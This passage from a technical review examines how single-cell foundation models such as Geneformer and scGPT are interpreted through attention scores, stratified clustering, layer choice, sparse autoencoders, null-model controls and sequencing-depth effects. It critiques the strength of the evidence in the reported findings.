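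Kendiukhov also followed two transcription factors, BATF and BACH2, that B cells use as they mature. Their representations moved closer to those of the B-cell markers from layer to layer, which Kendiukhov interprets as a trace of the order in which cells activate genes. But layers aren't stages of development, and repeated attention could pull together the representations of any genes expressed in the same cells. Kendiukhov hasn't confirmed the pattern with other samples.

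### Clustering the cells first

Averaging can also hide relationships between genes. Researchers often take the attention between two genes, averaged over many cells, as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, gives a simple formula for what happens if a link exists in only $n_1$ of $N$ cells:

$$\rho_{\text{pool}}\approx\frac{n_1}{N}\,\rho_1,$$

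where $\rho_1$ is the strength of the link in those cells and $\rho_{\text{pool}}$ is its strength in the average. A link with strength 0.6 in 100 of 1,000 cells shrinks to 0.06, and weak links that exist in every cell can then outrank it.

The proposed remedy is *Cell-State Stratified Interpretability* (CSSI). It groups cells with similar model embeddings into clusters, scores every pair of genes within each cluster, then combines the scores across clusters. The main version keeps each pair's highest score. If one cluster contained exactly the 100 relevant cells, the link would keep its strength of 0.6.

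The formula assumes that the link has zero strength everywhere else. Mixing cell types can instead create a correlation that is absent within each type. Suppose two genes have an average activity of 10 in B cells, where they vary independently with a variance of 1, and are inactive in the other 90% of cells. Their correlation is 0 within B cells but about 0.99 in the whole population, because both are active in the same type of cell. Clustering the cells would remove this apparent link.

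Kendiukhov reports that CSSI recovers known regulatory links up to 1.85 times better than pooling. The main text attributes this figure to brain tissue, but the supplement gives the same ratio for simulated data, where the method received the correct cell states. The gains on more realistic data are smaller:

| Test | Measure | Pooled | CSSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 600 cells in six states | F1 | 0.486 | 0.900 |
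| Data with the cell-type proportions of a real atlas, 200 cells | F1 | 0.405 | 0.655 |
| The same, 5,000 cells | F1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Eight types of blood cell | Known links found | 19 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Geneformer's attention in 497 brain cells, layer 8 | AUROC | 0.529 | 0.590 |
| The same, layer 13 | AUROC | 0.694 | 0.694 |

F1 combines the share of selected links that are correct with the share of correct links that the method selects. The result for blood cells was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In Geneformer, layer 8 had the largest gain of all 18 layers, while layer 13, the best layer for finding links, did not improve. The Geneformer figures use whichever version of CSSI worked best at each layer, which slightly favours the method.

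The gains in the simulations depend on grouping similar cells. When Kendiukhov assigned cells to clusters at random, CSSI did worse than pooling. This control is useful because taking the highest of several scores could raise the results even if the clusters meant nothing.

The evidence is mixed on whether pooling more cells makes attention scores worse in practice. Kendiukhov tested scGPT's attention on samples of 200, 1,000 and 3,000 kidney cells. The F1 score for the strongest links fell in all nine runs when the sample grew from 200 to 1,000 cells. But AUROC, which uses the ranking of all pairs, rose from 0.858 at 200 cells to 0.925 at 1,000 and 0.934 at 3,000.

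Both can be true if the known links move up the ranking on average while fewer of them reach the very top. But F1 is a poor guide here, because the reference database contained only 51 links among about 3.7 million possible pairs, and the method selected 100 targets for each of 1,930 genes. Even if it had found all 51, its F1 would have been only about 0.0005, so the decline is a difference between scores that were all close to zero.

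### Attention scores against simple gene statistics

Another test, besides recovering links from a database, is whether attention scores predict the effects of intervening on a gene. Kendiukhov used experiments that had reduced the activity of one gene at a time in a line of leukemia cells, and asked which other genes changed.

Geneformer's attention scores had an AUROC of 0.704, almost the same as plain correlations between the genes' activities (0.703). Combining three statistics about each candidate gene (its mean activity, its variance and the share of cells in which it went undetected) gave a much higher AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention scores to these statistics changed the AUROC by −0.0004.

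These statistics don't depend on which gene the experimenters targeted. They probably work because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. In a line of retinal cells, attention did score higher than correlation (0.747 to 0.658), but the simple statistics reached 0.942, and attention again added almost nothing to them.

Dilution across cell types can't easily explain this, because each experiment used a single cell line. Turning off the 50 attention heads that best matched known regulatory links also did not significantly change the predictions, while turning off 20 random heads lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.697. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study lacks a positive control, a case in which the same tests recover a known causal link.

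The finding applies to attention scores, not to everything inside the models. Kendiukhov has also searched the hidden states for SAE features and, in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026), for a map of blood-cell development.

### The best layer can depend on the cell's state

Researchers who average hidden states also have to choose a layer, and most benchmarks use the last one. Civale, Semeraro and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, tested whether one layer suits cells in different states. They used one donor's T cells, another type of immune cell, at rest and at 8 and 48 hours after activation.

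In each state, they selected 100 genes whose activity other researchers had reduced. They averaged the vectors of the cells with the same gene reduced, then checked whether genes with similar averages also had similar measured effects. These are vectors for whole cells, so the results may not hold for the vectors of individual genes. For Tahoe-X1, a model with 24 layers, the correlations were as follows:

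| State of the T cells | Best layer | Correlation at the best layer | Correlation at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 1 | 0.368 | 0.311 |
| 8 hours after activation | 4 | 0.444 | 0.437 |
| 48 hours after activation | 23 | 0.536 | 0.535 |

Civale and colleagues emphasise that the best layer moves from one end of the model to the other, but the choice of layer makes little difference in the activated cells. After 8 hours, the first layer scores 0.426 and the last 0.437, so a small amount of noise could change which one scores higher. Using the last layer clearly lowers the score only in the resting cells. In scFoundation, a smaller model with 12 layers, the best layers were 10, 12 and 6, and the last layer was never more than 0.02 below the best.

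The choice of layer mattered more when the task was to put developing blood cells in the right order. Tahoe-X1's correlation with the reference order was 0.763 at layer 16 and 0.584 at the last layer. Averaging last-layer vectors may therefore lose information because of the layer chosen as well as the averaging.

### Models that keep the context

The simplest alternative is not to average across cells. *Cell2Text* (2025) passes Geneformer's separate gene vectors for a cell to a language model, which writes a description of the cell. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) averages the numbers within each gene's vector to get one value per gene in each cell, then compares groups of genes between cell types. This keeps the cells separate but loses the direction of the vectors, since (2,0) and (0,2) would both become 1.

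*CellMSA* (2026) instead widens the context. For each cell, it retrieves similar cells, including some of the same type from other experiments, and gives them to the model together, without compressing each one into a single vector.

*Contextual AI models for single-cell protein biology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced PINNACLE, a model that represents proteins, the products of genes, with a separate vector for each cell type. It starts from a network of which proteins bind to each other. For each of 156 cell types, Li and colleagues kept only the proteins whose genes are more active in that type than in other cells. A neural network then learned 394,760 vectors, one for each protein in each cell type where its gene is active.

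PINNACLE still averages, but only across cells of the same type, because it uses their average activity to decide which proteins belong to that type. This hides differences between individual B cells, for example. Its vectors also group by cell type, but this is weak evidence that the model discovered those groups, because it was explicitly trained to tell cell types apart.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of averaging PINNACLE's vectors over cell types. They combined the vectors with information about the proteins' shapes and measured how much more similar binding proteins were than non-binding ones. For two pairs of proteins that matter in cancer treatment, the gaps in cosine similarity were 0.011 and 0.015 with a separate vector for each cell type, and 0.003 and 0.006 with averaged vectors. This favours keeping the vectors separate, but the test covers only two binding pairs, and averaging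 also moved all the similarities closer to 1, which could explain part of the smaller gaps.

A larger test asked which proteins are promising drug targets for two diseases. Li and colleagues trained one classifier for each disease on PINNACLE's vectors, measured its performance separately for each cell type, and compared the results with those of models that have one vector per protein:

| Share of cell types in which PINNACLE did better than | Rheumatoid arthritis | Inflammatory bowel disease |
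|---|---|---|
| A random-walk method | 100% | 100% |
| A graph attention network | 44.9% | 37.5% |
| BIONIC, which combines many networks | 18.6% | 8.6% |

So a context-specific vector is usually worse than BIONIC's single vector, and the benefit depends on choosing the right cell type. The best cell types for arthritis make biological sense, since the top three are immune cells. But with 156 cell types to choose from, some could beat BIONIC by luck, and a researcher would need to choose one before seeing the test results.

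OCCAM, from Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, takes another route. It has one vector for each cell and no vector for each gene in each cell. To predict the effect of changing a gene's activity, it describes the gene by fixed features, such as its protein's sequence and its known interactions, and uses these to rescale the cell's vector $z$:

$$\hat z=z+d_g\odot z,$$

where $d_g$ depends only on the gene and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number. If $d_g=(0.5,-0.5)$, a cell at (2,0) shifts by (1,0) and a cell at (0,2) shifts by (0,−1). The same description of a gene therefore has different effects in different cells. This is an interaction between gene and cell, which a single averaged shift couldn't represent.

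Bendidi and colleagues tested OCCAM on 611 genes in a line of liver cells. Its training data covered these genes in other cell lines and other genes in the liver cells, but not these genes in the liver cells. OCCAM predicted the pattern of changes better than four competing models, and better than reusing the effects measured in the other cell lines. The last comparison is the most relevant to averaging, because reusing an effect assumes that it doesn't depend on the cell. When the predictor had no training data from the tested cell line, OCCAM still distinguished the effects of different genes better than the alternatives, but predicting the actual activity levels remained difficult.

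## What has been extracted from models of cells, and does it survive controls?

Researchers have found structure in models of cells by mapping development, training SAEs and searching for shapes in the arrangement of gene vectors. Some of that structure may come from labels the researchers supplied, or from how many RNA molecules an experiment captured, so the choice of comparison matters.

### A map of blood development

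Stem cells develop along branching paths into red blood cells, T cells, B cells and other blood cells. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* describes a search for a *manifold* of this process, a smooth surface with few dimensions on which cells at neighbouring stages lie close together. An AI system tested dozens of candidate structures. To pass, a candidate had to preserve most of each point's nearest neighbours and reproduce known biological distances in held-out data. Blood development was the first to pass, and Kendiukhov then investigated it by hand.

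Each point on the map is an average over all the cells with the same donor, tissue and cell type, so the map can't show how one gene's representation changes from cell to cell. The first data set had 298 such points.

Kendiukhov turned the map into a standalone algorithm in three steps:

1. Take matrices from scGPT's attention heads and average them over the early, middle and late layers. Apply them to a cell's gene activity $x$ to get 2,400 features, $f(x)=[\,xA_{\text{early}}-xA_{\text{mid}}\,;\;xA_{\text{mid}}-xA_{\text{late}}\,]$.
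2. Train an adaptor that reduces the features to 10 numbers, so that distances between cells match the number of developmental steps between their types.
3. Train a small classifier or regression on the 10 numbers for each task.

The first step uses no labels, the second uses cell types and a curated tree of developmental stages, and the third uses the correct answers for the task.

As written, the first two steps are both linear, so together they amount to one matrix $M$ and a constant:

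$$z=xM+\text{constant}.$$

A gene's activity therefore contributes to the 10 numbers in the same way in every cell. An adaptor trained directly on gene activity could learn the same $M$, unless scGPT's matrices discard some directions. Comparing that adaptor with the one trained on scGPT would show how much scGPT contributes. The closest test in the study is a small network trained on gene activity without scGPT. This network was significantly better than the algorithm on two of eight classification measures, both about developmental stage, and worse on three about closely related cell types.

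Kendiukhov repeated the mapping on other data, with a required score of at least 0.80 for neighbours and 0.20 for each correlation with developmental distance:

| Data | Neighbours preserved | Correlation, held-out donors | Correlation, held-out branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data set | 0.979 | 0.496 | 0.382 |
| Lung cells | 0.617 | 0.687 | 0.058 |
| 564,253 other cells from the same atlas | 0.985 | 0.596 | 0.453 |

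The lung data failed the test. The larger set passed, but its selection excluded only cells, not donors, so the two sets may share some donors. A stricter test applied the finished map, without retraining, to immune cells from seven other cohorts and gave a correlation of 0.500.

The study puts the number of dimensions at 8 to 10. On the larger set, the overall score rose from 0.507 with three dimensions to 0.604 with six and 0.632 with 10. Kendiukhov reports no results above 10 dimensions for this test, so the upper end of the range may reflect where the search stopped.

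### How good is the extracted algorithm?

The algorithm's clearest success was in ordering cells by developmental stage. Its average rank correlation with the correct order, ignoring sign, was 0.439, compared with 0.331 for Palantir, the best of the established methods. However, the adaptor, unlike Palantir, had been trained on distances in a developmental tree, and the correct order came from the same kind of tree. The significance tests also assume that 88 splits of the data are independent, although the splits contain only 15 different test donors.

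A second comparison tested the algorithm against a standard probe, a three-layer network trained on scGPT's averaged hidden states. The algorithm did significantly better on six of the eight classification measures. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* also reports that the algorithm needs about 1,000 times fewer trained parameters than the probe (5 to 170 per task, against about 173,000).

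Those two results come from different versions. A range of 5 to 170 parameters fits the version that won on five measures, which has four dimensions and a linear readout. The version that won on six has a larger readout with roughly 830 to 2,900 parameters, or 60 to 210 times fewer than the probe. Neither count includes the adaptor, which has 24,000 weights if it reduces 2,400 features to 10.

The advantage also disappeared when standard clustering software grouped the cells without labels. Groups based on plain gene activity matched the known branches better than groups based on the algorithm's 10 numbers (0.393 against 0.330 on a common measure of agreement).

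If labels are available, a model can learn the hierarchy during training. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* introduces scOntoFM, whose training pulls together cells of the same type from different data sets and pushes related types apart. The training also makes the order of distances between cells follow the tree of cell types. The paper reports improvements on a range of tasks, especially those without further training. But finding the tree in this model's vectors would not be a discovery, because the model was trained to encode it using the labels.

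### Dictionaries of gene features

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* starts with unaveraged hidden states. Kendiukhov trained an SAE on each layer of Geneformer and scGPT, using the hidden state of one gene in one cell as each training example. Each SAE has four times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, with 32 active at a time.

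The Geneformer examples all came from one leukemia cell line. This kept the instances separate but covered few kinds of context. The scGPT examples were more varied and came from immune, kidney and lung cells.

To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest mean activation and checked whether they shared a known function, pathway or regulator. About 52% of Geneformer's 82,525 features matched at least one database entry, as did 31% of scGPT's 24,527. Typical matches were cell division and DNA repair. Using the mean reintroduces averaging across cells, so the label doesn't record in which cells a gene activated the feature.

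Kendiukhov also removed features from Geneformer one at a time. For 50 features with clear labels, the model's output changed more for genes that matched the label than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. In scGPT, the factor was 0.98, meaning both groups of genes changed about equally. The scGPT result is probably an underestimate, because Kendiukhov no longer had the cells' activity values and set them all to 1.

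Two of the study's figures are less informative than they seem. One is that 99.8% of Geneformer's features don't align with any of the 50 main directions of variation. Random directions in a space of 1,152 dimensions would hardly ever align with them either. The other is that Geneformer packs concepts into its hidden states at a ratio of more than 70 to 1. That ratio combines the dictionaries of all 18 layers. Each layer's ratio is at most 4 to 1, a limit Kendiukhov chose in advance.

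Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, tested whether the share of matches is a good measure by comparing SAE features with random directions. The SAE features came from scGPT and from small Transformers they had trained. The random directions matched known pathways at least as often as the SAE features did. A likely reason is that related genes already have similar hidden states, so a direction that scores one of them highly tends to score the others highly too.

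When Zhang and colleagues trained a second SAE in the same way, fewer than 5% of the features reappeared. They didn't test Geneformer's dictionaries, but their results suggest that a high share of matches is more evidence about the hidden states than about the features. A high share doesn't show that the SAE has found the units the model uses.

In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) made an easier comparison, between SAE features and single neurons. They trained the SAEs on vectors for whole cells from scGPT and an older model, scVI. An immunologist judged 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret, but for nearly half of them, neither the immunologist nor a search of known pathways found an interpretation.

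### Three transcription factors out of 48

A gene's pathway is a fairly general property. A harder question is whether the features reflect which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov tested this in leukemia cells with one gene's activity reduced, as in the tests of attention scores, but this time looked for changes in Geneformer's features.

Reducing a gene's expression changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases. Of the 100 genes, 48 encode transcription factors with known targets, and the changed features matched those targets for only three of the 48.

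The leukemia cells might have been too uniform for the SAE to learn about regulation, so Kendiukhov trained another SAE on both leukemia cells and cells from the three tissues. This one produced five matches, but none of the original three was among them. If each of the 48 transcription factors had a 5% chance of a false match, about 2.4 would match by chance, so neither result is clearly better than chance.

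*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer. The second SAE does make a lack of varied training data a less likely explanation. But other parts of the method could also have missed the targets:

- Reducing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average, and a list of 20 genes stands for each feature.
- The SAEs left 15 to 23% of the variance in Geneformer's hidden states unexplained.
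- The database of known targets is incomplete.

Geneformer processed cells in which the experimenters had already reduced the gene's activity, so its hidden states could reflect the targets only if the targets' activity had changed in those cells. Running the same test on the measured activity would also provide a useful baseline, showing how many of the 48 any method could have found.

### 141 hypotheses and their null models

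A null model is a version of the data without the structure of interest, and a result is convincing only if it exceeds what the null model produces. In February 2026, Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, reported a screen of 141 hypotheses about the geometry of gene vectors, which an AI system had proposed and tested. The null models ranged from weak to strict:

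| Null model | What it shuffles | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | The values in each dimension, across genes | The range of values in each dimension |
| Label permutation | Which pairs of genes count as regulator and target | The number of such pairs |
| Rewiring | Which genes are neighbours | Each gene's number of neighbours |
| Coexpression matching | Which pairs count as regulator and target, but only among similar pairs | Most of the closeness due to being active in the same cells |

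In the strictest test, a result had to exceed the 95th percentile of every null model.

One hypothesis was that gene vectors form loops, perhaps because regulation contains feedback. To find loops, researchers link all points within a certain distance of each other and gradually increase that distance. A loop appears when links close around a gap and disappears when the gap fills in. For four points at the corners of a square with sides of 1, the loop appears at a distance of 1 and disappears at about 1.41. Loops that last over a wide range of distances count as stronger evidence.

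scGPT's gene vectors had significantly more of this structure than shuffled ones in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue, and in all 12 for immune tissue and a second lung data set. Against rewired networks, none of 24 tests was significant.

Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. Simple arithmetic may also explain the result. A connected network with $G$ genes and $L$ links has $L-G+1$ independent cycles. Rewiring changes neither $G$ nor $L$, so a connected network with 350 genes and 2,100 links always has 1,751 cycles. Rewiring also breaks up the triangles that fill gaps, so a random network could easily have as many open loops as the real one. The comparison with shuffled vectors shows that the genes aren't arranged at random, but the loops needn't have any biological meaning.

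Coexpression accounted for part of another result. A distance based on random walks between neighbouring genes identified regulatory pairs slightly better than straight-line distance did, raising AUROC by 0.017. Matching pairs by coexpression reduced this gain to 0.008, and the gain was no longer significant in two of the three data sets.

The most robust result came from combining groups of neighbouring genes with a database that records which transcription factors activate or repress which genes. This combination raised the AUROC by 0.094 and exceeded its null models in every test, though the database supplies some of that information. Adding more biological annotation raised the gain to as much as 0.134, but the versions failed more of the controls as annotation was added, and the last ones failed in all nine groups of tests.

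### Why immune tissue?

In the strictest test, the average margin over the null models was +0.012 for immune tissue, −0.008 for lung and −0.023 for the second lung data set. Kendiukhov suggests that immune cells may have more clearly separated programs of gene activity, that the databases may cover immune genes better, or both.

A third possible explanation is that Kendiukhov averaged each gene's hidden states over all the cells in each data set, so genes active in the same cell type could group together just because they share a context. Matching gene pairs by coexpression should remove much of this effect, but it sorts the pairs into only five levels. Repeating the analysis within single cell types, as in the stratified method for attention scores, would test this explanation directly.

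Because of the averaging, the screen can compare immune tissue with lung tissue, but it can't show how a gene's vector differs between two cells of the same tissue. The averaging also limits the screen's comparison of scGPT with Geneformer. After alignment, the two models' gene vectors had a correlation of 0.80, which Kendiukhov takes as strong evidence that both have learned real biology. But both models processed cells from the same tissues, so coexpression in those cells could have produced some of the agreement.

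Rewiring also mattered in a simulation, where the true regulation is known. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with 128 genes and trained a version of scGPT to help predict what happens when one gene changes. They calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions and used these scores to look for the changed gene's direct targets.

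The changes in the simulated cells identified the targets much better than any score from the model. The test of 48 transcription factors lacked this baseline, which shows here that the data contained the information needed to identify the targets. In a more realistic test, the researchers assumed that a biologist knows only which of the six most strongly affected genes are direct targets. The model's scores easily beat randomly chosen targets, but not rewired networks. The scores picked out genes that change a lot, but did not distinguish direct targets from the rest.

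### Sequencing depth as part of the context

An experiment captures only some of a cell's RNA molecules, and the number it captures is the cell's *sequencing depth*. Depth affects a model's input even when the cell's biology is the same. A common scaling method converts one captured copy of a gene to $\log(1+10{,}000/N)$, where $N$ is the total number of molecules captured. The result is 1.79 if $N$ is 2,000 and 0.69 if $N$ is 10,000. Ranking the genes instead doesn't solve the problem, because deeper sequencing detects more genes, which can change the ranks of the others.

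Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a model's behaviour such simple factors explain. They approximated the predicted activity of gene $g$ in cell $c$ by

$$\hat y_{cg}=\mu_g+b_g+\sum_{k=1}^{3}v_{gk}u_{ck},$$

where $\mu_g$ is the gene's average in the data set and $b_g$ is a fixed correction for the gene. The three numbers $u_{ck}$ describe the cell, and the weights $v_{gk}$ determine how the gene responds to them. The last term is an interaction between gene and cell, but a very restricted one.

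In a small Transformer trained from scratch, the fixed corrections reproduced 29% of the variation in predictions around the genes' averages. Adding the three numbers per cell raised this to 80%, nearly as high as the agreement between separately trained copies of the model. The number of detected genes, a measure of depth, alone accounted for 68% of the improvement, and adding broad cell type raised the share to 85%. The weights $v_{gk}$ didn't correspond to any of 1,801 known gene sets after controlling for how common and how active the genes were.

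Pretrained scGPT depends less on depth than the small Transformer does, and cell type matters more than depth. The approximation fits both models about equally well overall, but in scGPT the fixed corrections for each gene account for more of the fit. The three numbers explain 47% of what remains after those corrections, compared with 76% in the small Transformer on the same data.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that depth affects the predictions by randomly discarding half of the molecules in each cell's visible input while leaving the correct answers unchanged. In the small Transformer, the predictions rose for genes with low activity and fell for genes with high activity, so subtracting one average from all the genes in a cell would not remove the effect of depth. The approximation, fitted only to untouched cells, predicted these shifts with an $R^2$ of 0.78 for the small Transformer and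 0.47 for scGPT.

Removing all variation in depth could also remove biological information, because depth varies with a cell's condition as well as with measurement quality. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model of which parts of a cell's DNA are accessible, with a penalty for encoding depth, the model lost most of its ability to identify cell types. The study of blood development corrected for donor and tissue but not for depth, so depth may still contribute to that map.

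### Which genes are present, and how active they are

A cell's type can largely be identified from which genes the experiment detects. Zhang and colleagues gave every detected gene the same activity value and retrained the probes that identify cell types. For both models, scGPT and scFoundation, the probes kept 98 to 101% of their advantage over a version with scrambled gene identities. About two-thirds of the non-zero values in the data are counts of a single molecule, which makes this result less surprising.

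scGPT also adds noise of its own. When it sorts activity values into its 50 bins, it breaks ties at random, so two genes with one molecule each can land in very different bins. Some of the variation in a gene's hidden state between cells can therefore come from the random choice of bin. In newly trained models, an input format without random ties, which uses each gene's rank and relative activity, raised the average score for identifying cell types from 0.66 to 0.77.

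To test how much pretrained models add, Zhang and colleagues applied PCA to a list of the genes detected in each cell. This baseline, which uses no neural network, identified cell types better than the small Transformers' cell vectors did. Pretrained scGPT did better than the baseline, so it adds something beyond a summary of the detected genes.

Attention scores have a similar weakness. Simple gene statistics outperformed them in the earlier tests, and a gene's overall level of attention separated known regulator-target pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.80. The part of the score specific to each pair did little better than chance.

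### A state that a probe can read but the model may not use

A linear probe recovered the three numbers that describe a cell from the small Transformer's hidden states, with an $R^2$ of 0.87 at the fifth of six layers. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the parts of the hidden states that lay along the probe's directions between cells. This transferred only 0.23% of the difference between the cells' outputs, less than swapping three random dimensions did.

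A probe can read a variable from a direction that has no effect on the output, even when the model uses that variable. Suppose a hidden state stores the same number $s$ twice, as $(s,s)$, and the output depends only on the second copy. A probe on the first copy reads $s$ perfectly, but changing that copy doesn't change the output. The small Transformer may contain similar duplicates, so the result is evidence that the model doesn't use the extracted directions, not that it lacks the state.

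At late layers, swapping only the directions chosen to maximise a swap's effect could transfer more than swapping the whole hidden state. The same happened in networks with random weights, so a large effect does not prove that the directions represent something the model has learned.

### Evidence that context changes a gene's contribution

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found more positive evidence in pretrained models. They trained probes to identify cell types from the hidden states of scGPT and Cell2Sentence, a family of language models that process a cell as a list of gene names ordered by activity. They then traced each prediction back through the model to find how much each gene contributed.

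Known marker genes ranked much higher by contribution to the predictions than by activity, so the predictions don't depend only on which genes are most active. The most active genes still contributed the most in total. In Cell2Sentence, their position could partly explain this, because they come first in the list. In the task of distinguishing closely related blood cells, markers also ranked higher in correct predictions than in incorrect ones.

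The researchers also calculated the contribution of pairs of markers that two similar cell types share, such as CCL5 and GZMA in two kinds of T cell, with and without interactions with the cell's other genes. Without these interactions, the contribution was close to zero in all four comparisons of cell types, but it was often much larger in the full cell. The markers therefore helped to distinguish the types mainly in combination with the rest of the cell.

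This is an interaction between gene and context, which averaging a gene's vectors over cells would hide. But in any model that combines its inputs, two genes out of a thousand may have little effect on their own. Repeating the calculation for randomly chosen pairs would show whether shared markers differ from other genes.
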